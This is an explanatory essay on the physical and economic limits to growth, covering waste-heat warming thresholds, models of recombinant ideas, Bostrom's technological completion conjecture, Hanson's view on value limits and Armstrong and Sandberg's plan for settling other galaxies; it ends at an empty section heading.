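Waste heat from human energy use now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, which warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Greenhouse gases from human activity add 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much. Six more doublings of energy use would raise waste heat to roughly that level, and nine would raise it to about 20 watts per square metre, enough to warm the Earth by 6 degrees.

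Balbi and Lingam choose 6 degrees as one threshold because some ecological models suggest that rapid warming of that size could cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Their other threshold is 42 degrees, at which the Earth could start to lose its water to space. If energy use grew by 1% a year from today's level, warming would reach 6 degrees in about 630 years and 42 degrees in about 840. At 2.3% a year, it would take about 270 and 370 years.

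This crude model leaves out changes in clouds, ice and the atmosphere, and Balbi and Lingam expect the real warming to be greater than it predicts. But even a large error would change the dates only modestly. If each unit of energy produced a tenth as much heat, the thresholds would be reached about a century later at 2.3% growth.

An error in the growth rate matters much more. According to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018), von Hoerner calculated "doomsday" years between 2020 and 2050 for several consequences of growth, including catastrophic direct heating. Direct heating is nowhere near that level. His formula could be correct and his date still wrong, because growth did not continue as he extrapolated.

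### Why sunlight is different

Coal, oil, gas, uranium and fusion fuel all add heat to the Earth by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the fuel. A solar panel that captures sunlight the ground would have absorbed adds no extra heat, because that sunlight would have become heat anyway. This is true even if the electricity runs a motor first, since it still ends up as heat.

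A panel adds heat only when it is darker than the surface it covers and so absorbs light that would have gone back into space. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

extra heat = P × (A − Aₛ)/(1 − Aₛ)

where *P* is the sunlight that the panels absorb, and *A* and *A*ₛ are the fractions of light that the planet and the panels reflect. The Earth reflects about 30%. Perfectly black panels would therefore add 0.3 watts of heat for each watt they absorbed, compared with a full watt for each watt of nuclear or fossil energy.

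This comparison understates the heat that solar power adds, because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into electricity. A black panel that converts only a fifth would add 1.5 watts of heat for each watt of electricity. The figure would often be lower in practice, since clouds do much of the Earth's reflecting and much of the ground is darker than the planet as a whole. Panels would add little heat on dark ground but could add a lot on bright desert sand.

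A completely black Earth would be about 27 degrees warmer if the greenhouse effect stayed the same. Solar power on the ground could therefore warm the planet past the 6-degree threshold, but it would run out of sunlight before reaching 42 degrees. Mirrors or satellites that redirect sunlight to Earth add new heat, as fusion does.

Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, argue that energy and heat would limit the size of the Earth's economy even if carbon emissions stopped. Whether the economy ever reaches that limit depends on how much energy it needs for each unit of output. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, combined simple economic and physical models and found that waste heat could limit growth within a few hundred years or never, depending on which plausible assumptions they used.

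Waste heat limits how much energy a civilisation can use on one planet, but not how much it can use in total. People could move heavy industry into space, where it could radiate heat over a much larger area. They could also shade the Earth to offset the extra heat, though this would leave less sunlight for solar power.

### Parts that can hardly improve

Some common technologies are already close to their physical limits. Murphy puts the efficiency of electric motors at 80–90%, so a perfect motor would do at most a quarter more work with the same electricity. He estimates that LED lamps could become only about three times as efficient. Vinding, in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, notes that the best solar panels already turn more than 40% of the light they receive into electricity, and concludes that many technologies cannot improve by orders of magnitude.

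Signalling speed also has a physical ceiling. Light in an optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so no invention could send messages across an ocean more than about 1.5 times as fast as fibre does by the same route.

But a limit on one part need not limit the whole system. A factory can install more motors, make them more cheaply or redesign the process to need fewer. Binder's solar panels are no more efficient than the best ones today, but they recover the energy used to make them far sooner because they use much less material. Lloyd's ultimate laptop gets round the limit on signalling speed by working in parallel. Each bit could flip billions of times while a signal crossed the machine, so the laptop would be very fast at tasks it could divide up but much slower when each step needed data from the other side.

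Murphy thinks a limit on physical resources would stop economic growth. If half the economy depended on physical goods when their supply stopped growing, and the whole economy kept growing 2.3% a year, physical goods would make up only 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be almost free, so one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. Murphy concludes that scarce necessities would keep a substantial share of the economy, so the rest could not keep growing while their supply stayed fixed.

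Murphy's conclusion follows if physical goods are a weak link that people cannot easily replace. Abbot and Malani find historical evidence that people can switch away from scarce resources. This weakens his argument as applied to any single material, though it is harder to see what could replace energy itself.

### Room for a fast century

The next table shows how long energy use could keep doubling before it met each ceiling.

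| Ceiling | Doublings from today | At 2.3% a year | At one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New heat warms the Earth by 6 degrees | 9 | 270 years | 9 years |
| New heat warms the Earth by 42 degrees | 12 | 370 years | 12 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 13 | 400 years | 13 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 1,350 years | 44 years |
| All starlight within reach of light-speed craft | 72 or 56 | 2,200 years | 56 years |

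The last row has two figures because slower growth gives the craft time to reach more stars.

Energy use could not double every year for a century. At that rate, it would reach the Earth's limits in about a decade, and could keep doubling only if industry had moved into space by then. Within 56 years, continued doubling would require expansion faster than light. But energy use could grow by about 36% a year for a century before it matched the Sun's output. These limits therefore give no reason to expect growth to stay near 2% or 3% a year, or to rule out several decades of growth ten times as fast.

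Hanson's count of atoms leaves room for even more growth. An economy that doubled every year for a century would grow about 10³⁰-fold. Output equal to one person's share today would then have to come from less than a millionth of a gram of the solar system's matter, which is still about 10¹⁷ atoms.

The limits on computing would also allow a decade of very fast progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario requires AI research effort to grow 10⁷-fold in ten years, and their aggressive one requires 10¹⁴-fold growth. If effective compute is a fair measure of that effort, the software gains Forethought estimates would be enough for the conservative scenario, but the aggressive one would also require better chips or more of them. A second decade at the aggressive pace would bring total growth to 10²⁸-fold, more than Forethought thinks the Earth could support.

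## Whether useful ideas run out

Physics limits how much matter and energy a civilisation can use, but it does not obviously limit how much people can learn or how well they can live. Invention might still end, and people who expect it to can mean any of three things. Researchers might run out of truths to discover. The remaining truths might not let anyone do something new or do an old thing more cheaply. Or new discoveries might be useful but hardly improve anyone's life.

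New ideas, useful ideas, and ideas that improve on what we already have could run out at very different times. Mathematicians will never run out of digits of pi, but almost nobody has a use for the trillionth. The billionth love song would be useful, since people could dance to it, but they would be about as happy dancing to an earlier one.

### Truths at a rising price

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thinks that scientists will never run out of truths, but that each advance will cost more than the last. Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, compares scientists to explorers who search ranges of temperature, pressure and field strength instead of places. They began near the conditions of everyday life, where their senses were enough. Once they have made the main discoveries that one generation of instruments allows, they need a new one,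 typically about ten times as powerful on some measure.

Galileo made discoveries by rolling balls down slopes, as Crawford points out, while physicists now need instruments that can cost billions of dollars. Old equipment gets cheaper but stops being useful for frontier research. Rescher's example is the emanation electroscope, which physicists invented around 1900 to measure how fast a gas loses its radioactivity. By the time high schools could afford one, research laboratories had stopped using theirs. Physical limits add to the cost. No accelerator can push a particle past the speed of light and no refrigerator can reach absolute zero, and Rescher argues that each step towards such a limit is much harder than the one before.

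Suppose that each generation of instruments costs ten times as much as the last. A science budget that grows 3% a year grows tenfold about every 78 years, so scientists could afford a new generation that often. If the budget stopped growing when it was just enough to buy one generation a year, they would save 10 years for the next generation, 100 years for the one after that, then 1,000. They would buy only five more generations in a million years. In *Priceless Knowledge?*, Rescher likewise argues that science has no limit in theory but is limited by what people can afford.

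His argument applies best to fundamental physics. A chemist who wants a better catalyst, or a programmer who wants a faster algorithm, can work with physical laws that have been settled for decades. Fundamental science could therefore become unaffordable long before useful ideas ran out.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Many inventions combine things that already exist. An inventor with *n* components can form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 different pairs. The number of subsets of any size is 2ⁿ, because each component is either included or left out.

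| Components | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about 10³⁰ |
| 266 | 35,245 | about 10⁸⁰ |

The last figure is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation. The American patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories, and the number of ways to combine those has about 45,000 digits. No civilisation will run out of combinations to try, but most may be worthless. George Akerlof is said to have raised this concern when he and other economists first discussed these calculations, asking whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream.

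Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant growth*, modelled an economy in which researchers produce new ideas by combining old ones, much as plant breeders cross varieties. Each useful new idea can then be combined with all the others. The next table follows the essay's example, in which researchers start with 100 ideas, test every new pair in each round and find that 1% of the pairs are useful.

| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test | Useful ideas found |
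|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | about 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | about 153 million | about 1.5 million |

If each test cost $1 million, the sixth round would cost less than a tenth of American output in 2020, and the seventh would cost more than seven years of the country's output. From then on, the supply of untested pairs would no longer matter, and the pace of progress would depend on how many tests people could pay for. Weitzman's main result is that the final limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into working ones. Growth settles at a steady percentage rate, since each success adds income that can pay for more tests.

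The result assumes that the useful share stays constant. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine and can become infinite if they become easier to combine. We cannot tell which will happen from the number of combinations alone.

If researchers had to check every subset of components, thinking a million times as fast would let them handle only 20 more components, because each extra component doubles the number of subsets. Good researchers don't search this way. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never even entered his mind. In the model the essay describes, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume that researchers become worse at picking out useful combinations as the possibilities multiply. Progress then slows but never stops, and Agrawal and his colleagues doubt that AI could prevent the slowdown in the long run.

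### When good ideas are rare

Weitzman's model counts useful ideas, but a light bulb is valuable mainly because it is better than a candle, not because it adds a second source of light. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) therefore assumes that each combination, or recipe, has its own productivity and that people use only the best one they have found.

After researchers have tested *K* recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in *K*. How much better it will be depends on how quickly very good recipes thin out. In one standard case, the exponential distribution, the best of *K* recipes has a productivity of roughly

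best = (ln K)/θ

where a higher θ (theta) means that good recipes are rarer. To double the best productivity, researchers have to square the number of recipes they have tested, from a million to a trillion and then to a trillion trillion. If the number of recipes grew at a steady percentage rate, productivity would rise only by equal steps, and its percentage growth would fade towards zero.

But the number of recipes can grow much faster than that. With *N* ingredients there are 2ᴺ recipes, so ln *K* is proportional to *N*. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, which doubles ln *K* and therefore the best productivity. If researchers add 2% more ingredients each year, productivity grows exponentially at 2% a year. It grows more slowly than the number of recipes because good recipes become rare so quickly.

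Jones shows that the outcome changes with the assumption about rarity.

| How productivity varies among recipes | Growth when ingredients increase at a steady percentage rate |
|---|---|
| Outstanding recipes are fairly common (Pareto or lognormal distribution) | keeps accelerating |
| Outstanding recipes are rare (exponential or normal) | steady percentage rate |
| Outstanding recipes are extremely rare (Gompertz) | equal steps, so the percentage rate falls |

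If there is a best possible recipe, productivity approaches the level it allows and growth stops. Jones's growth results assume that there is no best recipe, so they cannot settle whether useful ideas run out. They show that a vast number of possible combinations is compatible with almost any path of future growth. Even when growth is steady, income per person grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of the number of researchers, so its growth would fade if that number stopped rising.

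In the model, researchers also learn the productivity of every recipe an ingredient makes possible, without paying for each test. If every test cost money, as in Weitzman's model, research budgets could not keep up with the number of tests needed and progress would slow.

Some evidence suggests that combinations matter. Jones cites a study by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, which found that the share of American patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. More than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. Jones's model also predicts a growing flow of valuable new ideas, and counts of patents and scientific papers have risen. However, patent counts depend on law and business strategy as well as invention, and none of this evidence shows how rare the best undiscovered recipes are.

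### Is it too early for "peak ideas"?

Some people think the best ideas have already been found. The economist Robert Gordon argues that the great inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as cars and electricity, could happen only once. Crawford replies that every invention happens only once, and that there will be something to invent as long as anyone is ill, inconvenienced or worried about the price of groceries.

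He compares ideas to minerals. A mine runs out, but people find new deposits and learn to use poorer ores. New fields of technology open up in the same way, as computing did in the 20th century and mRNA technology did in the 21st. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks invention is nearly finished, because people in 1870 could not have listed the fields that were about to open. It is a much weaker guide to the next million years, because the Earth holds a finite amount of copper, even though miners have kept finding new deposits for thousands of years.

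Crawford is more worried about running out of researchers than ideas. He expects the world's population to level off, perhaps at about 11 billion, and only a fraction of a percent of people now do research. If that fraction is 0.2% and society raises it to 10%, research effort would grow 50-fold. That increase would last only about 73 years if effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Crawford thinks AI researchers could remove this limit. They would not, however, increase the supply of good ideas.

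### What knowledge could achieve

The physicist David Deutsch argues that only physical law sets a permanent limit on progress. In a passage from his 2011 book, reproduced in a reader's notes titled *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, he divides all physical transformations into those that the laws of nature forbid and those that people could achieve with the right knowledge. In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) proposes rebuilding fundamental physics around a similar division, with laws that state which transformations are possible instead of predicting what will happen next.

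A simple reason to accept the division is that if people could never bring about some transformation, however much they knew, their failure would be a regularity of nature, and so presumably a consequence of its laws. The obvious objection is that the claim is close to a tautology, because it says only that people can do whatever is possible once they know how. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* replies that Deutsch's real point is that only physical law prevents people from gaining the knowledge, and adds that he does not guarantee they will gain it.

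Deutsch's claim is compatible with Rescher's. His division between possible and impossible transformations applies to those "in a given time with given resources", so building an instrument that requires more metal than a civilisation can reach counts as impossible. The two also agree that science has no natural end. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch told the science writer John Horgan that he does not expect a final theory of physics, because deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems.

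Endless problems need not bring endless gains, though. If people removed half of the world's remaining troubles every century, they would make progress forever, but the total gain could never exceed that of removing all the troubles they started with. Deutsch may be right that knowledge has no end, but life could still approach a limit in how good it gets.

### The technological completion conjecture

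Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in the longer version of "The Future of Humanity", is that people will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

Bostrom's conjecture covers only "important basic" capabilities, whereas EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* covers all the capabilities that physics allows. The broader version is hard to believe, because nobody could develop even a tiny fraction of the 10⁸⁰ combinations of 266 components. Bostrom's version could still be true, since people might learn to stop ageing or travel between stars without trying every possible way of doing so.

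Bostrom thinks that short-term choices affect when a capability arrives more than whether it does. If nobody funds a technology, people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the technology so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He says the conjecture could still fail if a possible technology is too difficult even for an endless effort, or if people never develop it although research continues elsewhere.

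The condition that efforts continue could also fail. Human extinction would end them, and Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster below 25%. He finds it harder to imagine a collapse that people survive but can never recover from. A deliberate end to research would have to be worldwide, leave no underground movement able to continue, and last for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom allows that a very stable government with powerful surveillance might preserve the status quo, although the technology it needed might transform human life.

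If research costs rise as Rescher describes, research could stop without anyone banning it. People might lose interest in paying for the next generation of instruments, even if it would lead to something important.

The conjecture would be true whether people obtained the last important capability in 2100 or in a million years. But the longer a technology takes, the less likely it is that the conjecture's condition, that research continues, will hold until it arrives. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that research ends for good. A technology that needs another century of work would then have about a 90% chance of arriving, while one that needs 10,000 years would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance. Anyone who uses the conjecture to predict that humanity will obtain a difficult technology must therefore also argue that it will come soon, or that civilisation will become very safe.

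### Hanson, Caplan and the end of art

Hanson expects innovation to stop adding much to economic growth within a million years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes his calculation in *The Age of Em* that growth at the last century's rates for another million years would multiply the economy by 10³⁰⁰⁰. He thinks an increase that large is physically impossible, at least for minds like ours. The correct figure is far larger, because 10³⁰⁰⁰ corresponds to one doubling a century, and an economy that doubled every 20 years would grow about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰-fold.

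Caplan objected in a post for Econlib (2010) that if there is only so much useful technology to discover, then by the same reasoning there is only so much interesting art to create, and art will end too. One might answer that science is about truth and art is about creativity, but Caplan asks whether "useful" is more like "true" or "interesting". Even if science stood still, people might go on inventing new applications forever.

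On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson agreed that discoveries would continue, because the space of combinations is far too large to exhaust. But he argued that eventually each new story, device or theorem will have very close substitutes among billions of earlier ones, so it will add little value for "creatures like us". People may enjoy novelty for its own sake, but he thinks this cannot contribute much to economic growth.

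This is why the comparison with art doesn't show that growth can continue forever. Composers could keep concert audiences from getting bored by writing a new symphony every year, each as good as the last, without ever making audiences happier than before. Caplan is right that creation need not end, but growth requires each generation to be better off than the one before.

Hanson's conclusion assumes that there is some limit to how good life can get, but it hardly depends on how high that limit is. If the best possible life were a million times as good as today's, improvement at 2% a year would reach it in about 700 years. If it were 10¹⁰⁰ times as good, that would take about 11,600 years. A million years is therefore a very cautious deadline, unless value has no limit.

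Our descendants might change their minds so that they could enjoy ever rarer discoveries without limit. Hanson accepts that such creatures are possible, but says we are not like them and do not have unlimited sympathy for them. He also doubts that competition would produce them. In his view, people evolved to value rare creations because making or finding them shows ability, and ability has limits.

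The argument about evolution is weaker than the rest, because people who could redesign their minds would not have to wait for competition to change them. Whether value has a limit then depends partly on whose enjoyment counts. Someone who cares as much about the pleasures of descendants with redesigned minds as about their own could accept everything Hanson says about human beings and still reject his conclusion.

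Even after innovation stopped adding much value, the economy could grow by reaching new matter and energy. Hanson points out that in a million years it could spread no more than a million light-years from home. By then, the speed of light would limit its resource growth to roughly 0.0003% a year.

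## How fast a civilisation could settle space

No civilisation can spread faster than light, but it might spread far more slowly, because it has to build spacecraft, find the energy to launch them and stop them at their destinations. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) analysed each of these tasks in *Eternity in six hours*. They conclude that humanity could start settling every galaxy within reach a few decades after it began mining Mercury, and that the launches would take only a few hours of the Sun's energy output.

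Their plan is exploratory engineering, not a prediction that anyone will try it. It assumes that people will eventually be able to do anything that already happens in nature. This covers self-copying machines, because cells copy themselves, and artificial intelligence, because brains exist. The plan also assumes that people can automate any task they can perform.

### Taking Mercury apart

The launches need far more power than the Earth could supply, so the civilisation would first build a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Machines use the power to dig up rock, throw it into space with electromagnetic launchers and turn half of it into mirrors and collectors that orbit the Sun. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which lets the machines dig faster.

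"Eternity in Six Hours" assumes that the solar collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful energy, that a tenth of this energy goes into lifting material off Mercury, and that each batch of rock takes five years to become working collectors. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and most of the planet is removed in the last four years. The finished swarm would need very little material for its size. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere as wide as the planet's orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

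The five-year wait limits this schedule much more than the energy supply does. On these figures, a collector takes under three days to supply as much energy as was used to mine, lift and process its material. The formula Binder uses for construction delays then gives a doubling time of eight or nine months, close to his results for industry on Earth. Growing from the first square kilometre to the complete swarm takes about 55 doublings. Starting with a plant a thousand times smaller would add ten more, or about seven years.

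If each batch of collectors took 50 years instead of five, the swarm would double about every five years, and using up Mercury would take two to three centuries. The job would take less than ten times as long because each generation of collectors would have more time to gather energy before the next was ready, so fewer generations would be needed.

### What the six hours mean

Each spacecraft carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself and other equipment from local material. The replicator's mass matters a great deal. Freitas's cautious 1980 design for a self-replicating probe had a replicator of about 500 tonnes. At the other extreme, a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak tree that makes more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a replicator of 30 grams, including the computer and the manipulator arms.

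The replicator also needs a rocket to slow it down on arrival. Fixed launchers near the Sun accelerate the craft, so it carries no fuel for that. The table gives the four versions considered.

| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies within reach | Probes per galaxy | Time for the swarm to collect the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
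| Nuclear fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes |

The six hours come from the fusion version. Each 15-tonne probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach 80% of light speed, so 1.5 billion of them need about 1.4 × 10³⁰ joules. The launchers waste half the energy they receive, which doubles the requirement. The swarm delivers 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts and would collect that much in six hours. (This is two hours of the Sun's total output, since the swarm loses two-thirds of the sunlight.)

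The figure therefore leaves out the decades of construction, the millions of years of travel and any limit on how fast the launchers could work. Sending off every probe in six hours would mean firing 70,000 a second, but the launches could be spread over a longer period. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a civilisation with a swarm could power the launches with a tiny surplus of its energy. This depends on the small payload. With a replicator of 500 tonnes, the fusion version would require 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

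### How far the probes could go

The reachable universe is the region that a craft leaving now could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its edge at 16.5 billion light years for something travelling at light speed, and estimates that the region contains about 20 billion galaxies. (Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which probably explains most of the difference between the two totals.) The expansion of space carries galaxies beyond the edge away too fast for anything sent from here now, even light, to reach them.

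The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that such an edge exists only if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. The standard model of cosmology implies that it will, but Ord warns that this is not settled. If the acceleration ended, the limits would need recalculating.

Probes launched at 50% of light speed could reach only about a thirty-sixth as many galaxies as probes launched at 99%. This is partly because volume rises with the cube of distance. The expansion of space also slows a coasting probe, so one launched at half the speed of light covers only about a quarter of the distance that light does. Ord points out that a craft could avoid this loss of distance by stopping along the way and accelerating again. It would then cover half the distance that light does and could reach about an eighth of his 20 billion galaxies.

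### Stopping and starting again

A probe has to slow down before it can use anything it finds. The mass it needs at launch follows from the relativistic form of Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation,

m₀/m₁ = exp[artanh(v/c) / (u/c)]

where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the masses before and after slowing down, *v* is the speed the probe has to lose, *c* is the speed of light and *u* measures how much push the rocket gets from its fuel. For fusion, *u*/*c* is 0.084. Stopping from 80% of light speed then takes a probe about 450,000 times as heavy as its payload, which turns 30 grams into nearly 14 tonnes. Stopping from 99% would take more than a billion tonnes, and this is why the fastest probes use antimatter or no rocket at all.

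Probes without rockets would rely on the expansion of space to slow them down, which works only for very distant galaxies and makes the journey longer. A magnetic sail, which would brake against a galaxy's magnetic field, might save most of the fuel. Armstrong and Sandberg leave the sail out to keep their estimate cautious.

After landing on an asteroid, the replicator builds solar collectors, then mines and factories, and eventually a new Dyson swarm. The swarm launches probes at every star in the galaxy almost simultaneously. Because each probe flies straight to its target, two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star. In older models, settlers make short hops from one star to the next and need many more generations.

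| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Mine all of Mercury | 31 years |
| Put the last collectors into orbit | up to 5 more years |
| Collect the energy for the fusion probes | 6 hours |
| Reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, at 80% of light speed | about 3 million years |
| Build a swarm there | decades |
| Cross a galaxy as wide as the Milky Way at 50% of light speed | about 200,000 years |
| Reach the most distant galaxies | tens of billions of years |

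Delays before launch hardly affect when probes reach other galaxies. If dismantling Mercury took three centuries, the first probe would reach Andromeda about 0.01% later.

### What exists and what nobody has built

The plan combines familiar physics with machines that range from plausible to highly speculative.

| Step | What exists now | What nobody has built |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Living things that copy themselves, automated factories | A 30-gram machine that can turn an asteroid into an industry |
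| Mining Mercury | Mines, solar panels, small electromagnetic launchers | Mines that run and enlarge themselves on another planet |
| Dyson swarm | Solar-powered spacecraft | Collectors that beam power across millions of kilometres |
| Launch | Electromagnetic launchers at low speeds | A launcher that reaches even 1% of light speed |
| Slowing down | Fission reactors | A fission, fusion or antimatter rocket that can stop from half the speed of light or more |
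| Survival | Spacecraft that have worked for almost 50 years | Spacecraft that repair themselves for millions of years |

Armstrong and Sandberg think a major government could set up a small mine on Mercury with today's technology, though at great cost, so the start of the plan is the easiest part to believe. The replicator is much harder to judge. Acorns show that a gram of matter can grow into something large, but an oak has soil, air and water, while a replicator would have to do without them and also build rockets.

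The launchers get the least attention. To bring a probe to 80% of light speed, an electromagnetic launcher would need a barrel about six million kilometres long, or 16 times the distance to the Moon, even if the probe could withstand an acceleration a million times the Earth's gravity. Lasers or particle beams might push the probe through open space instead. Armstrong and Sandberg mention all these methods but admit that they have not gone into much technical detail.

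The calculations also work only if a fusion probe burns nearly all of its own structure as it slows down, until only the 30-gram replicator remains. Near the end, the engine could weigh no more than a few grams, and no known fusion reactor design is anywhere near that small.

### Heat, dust and wear

Heat may be the most serious problem with the timetable. Removing Mercury takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules to overcome its gravity, and under the schedule most of that would be used within four years. If 1% of this energy stayed on the planet as heat, the surface would have to reach roughly 2,000 °C to radiate it away, hot enough to melt iron. Armstrong and Sandberg also allow nine times as much energy for processing and losses, and some of that would heat the planet too. They say only that cooling the core could be a worry and that its heat might be useful. If the surface had to stay below about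 700 °C, the work would take more than a century even with a 1% loss. Machines could speed it up by sending heat away in the launched rock or by building radiators much larger than the planet.

Dust threatens the fastest probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram hits as hard as a grenade, which is the most that Armstrong and Sandberg think a sturdy probe could survive. They fold each probe into a cross-section of one square centimetre to make collisions rarer. The number of probes needed for one to arrive, on average, is

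R = exp(dAρ)

where *d* is the distance, *A* the cross-section and ρ (rho) the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. On the longest journeys, a probe would meet 3.4 dangerous grains on average, so about one in 31 would get through. Armstrong and Sandberg send 40, which would give a 73% chance that at least one arrives.

This result is sensitive to the amount of dust, because the number of probes needed grows exponentially with it. Ten times as much dust would raise the requirement for the most distant galaxies from 31 probes to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg say that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Their formula implies a milder effect, since 31 probes would still be enough to reach a galaxy about 1.3 billion light years away, a tenth as far as the most distant ones. Slower probes would also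 be more likely to survive, because only larger grains could destroy them. More dust would therefore shrink the region a civilisation could settle, but not necessarily to a few galaxies.

A shortfall in rocket efficiency would matter less. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a fission rocket gets 90% of the energy theoretically available from its uranium, while present reactor designs could exceed 50%. At 50%, the launch mass would rise from 35 tonnes to about 3,400 tonnes, and the launches would need roughly two days of the swarm's output instead of half an hour.

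Nobody has experience making machines that last for millions of years. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe can lie inert on the way to another star, it can probably lie inert on the way to another galaxy. This argument is weak because the second journey may be a million times as long, and damage too slow to show up in a century could destroy the probe. Ord suggests tough construction, self-repair and spare copies, and thinks such journeys would be particularly difficult for biological humans.

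Sending spare probes helps a lot when failures are independent, but not if all the probes have the same hidden flaw. If a probe had a 1% chance of failing in each million years, only about one in 23,000 would survive for a billion years. A civilisation could send 23,000 fusion probes to every galaxy using about eight years of the swarm's output.

In Orbiter's *The Outer Limits?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that we do not even know whether terraforming, the large-scale engineering of a planet's climate, is possible. He adds that most of the radical inventions of recent decades manipulate very small things, such as electronics and genes, while our ability to move large masses has stalled. Airliners, for example, fly at about 500 miles an hour, as they did 50 years ago.

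Armstrong and Sandberg's plan does not involve terraforming, because their machines need rock and sunlight rather than a stable climate. Terraforming would matter more to people who wanted to live on the surface of other planets. Frank's remark about moving large masses is a stronger objection, since the plan depends on lifting a whole planet and then launching tonnes of machinery at close to the speed of light. He argues that progress may be slow in the fields that settlement needs, however fast computing advances, but he does not claim that any physical law forbids the plan.

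### When to set out

A later, faster starship might overtake an earlier one. Travellers who expect this may keep putting off their departure, a problem that Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called an incentive trap. He showed that there is nevertheless a best time to leave.

Suppose that the attainable speed grows at a continuous rate *g*, and that the trip would take *T*₀ years at today's speed. Someone who leaves after *t* years arrives after

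t + T₀e^(−gt)

years. Waiting for one more year shortens the trip by a fraction *g* of its length. That saves more than a year as long as the trip takes longer than 1/*g* years, so the earliest arrival comes from leaving when the trip would take exactly 1/*g* years.

If travel speed grows by 1.4% a year, the trip that arrives earliest takes 71 years. Reaching Barnard's Star, six light years away, in that time means travelling at 8.4% of light speed. Leaving 50 years before the best departure date would delay arrival by 22 years, and leaving 50 years after it would delay arrival by 14.

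Kennedy, however, calculated that travellers should leave in about 635 years and spend 145 years on the way, according to Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020). A 145-year trip fits speed growth of about 0.7% a year. Speed would grow at that rate if the energy available for each launch rose by 1.4% a year, because a craft's speed rises with the square root of its energy when it travels well below the speed of light.

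How long travellers should wait depends heavily on how fast top speeds grow. Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, estimates that they grew 4.72% a year between a steam locomotive of 1804 and Voyager 1 in 2015. If speed grows 1.4% a year from Voyager's 17 kilometres per second, travellers to Barnard's Star should wait about 520 years. At Heller's rate they should wait only about 180, though he does not claim that this rate will continue. Voyager left the Earth in 1977, so its speed is also evidence for Frank's view that progress in moving things has stalled.

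The formula breaks down near the speed of light, because speed can't keep growing at the same rate. Heller finds that for nearby stars, waiting gains nothing once the trip would take about 20 years. For Alpha Centauri, the best speed is 19.6% of light speed, close to the 20% that the Breakthrough Starshot project hopes to reach by pushing tiny sails with lasers.

Very fast progress would also change the calculation. If attainable speed doubled every year, the formula would give a trip of 1.4 years, which is impossible because the nearest star is more than four light years away. Travellers should then wait until their craft could approach light speed, but the wait might be only about 15 years. Kennedy thought travellers should plan around steady growth. In a passage that Centauri Dreams quotes, he argues that it would be wrong to delay in the hope of a breakthrough.

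When the destination is another galaxy, it is worth waiting much longer for a small gain in speed. Ignoring the expansion of space, a craft travelling at 99.9% of light speed would take about 9 million years less to reach a galaxy a billion light years away than one travelling at 99%. If another thousand years of research made the higher speed possible, the later craft would still arrive long before the earlier one.

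### What delay costs

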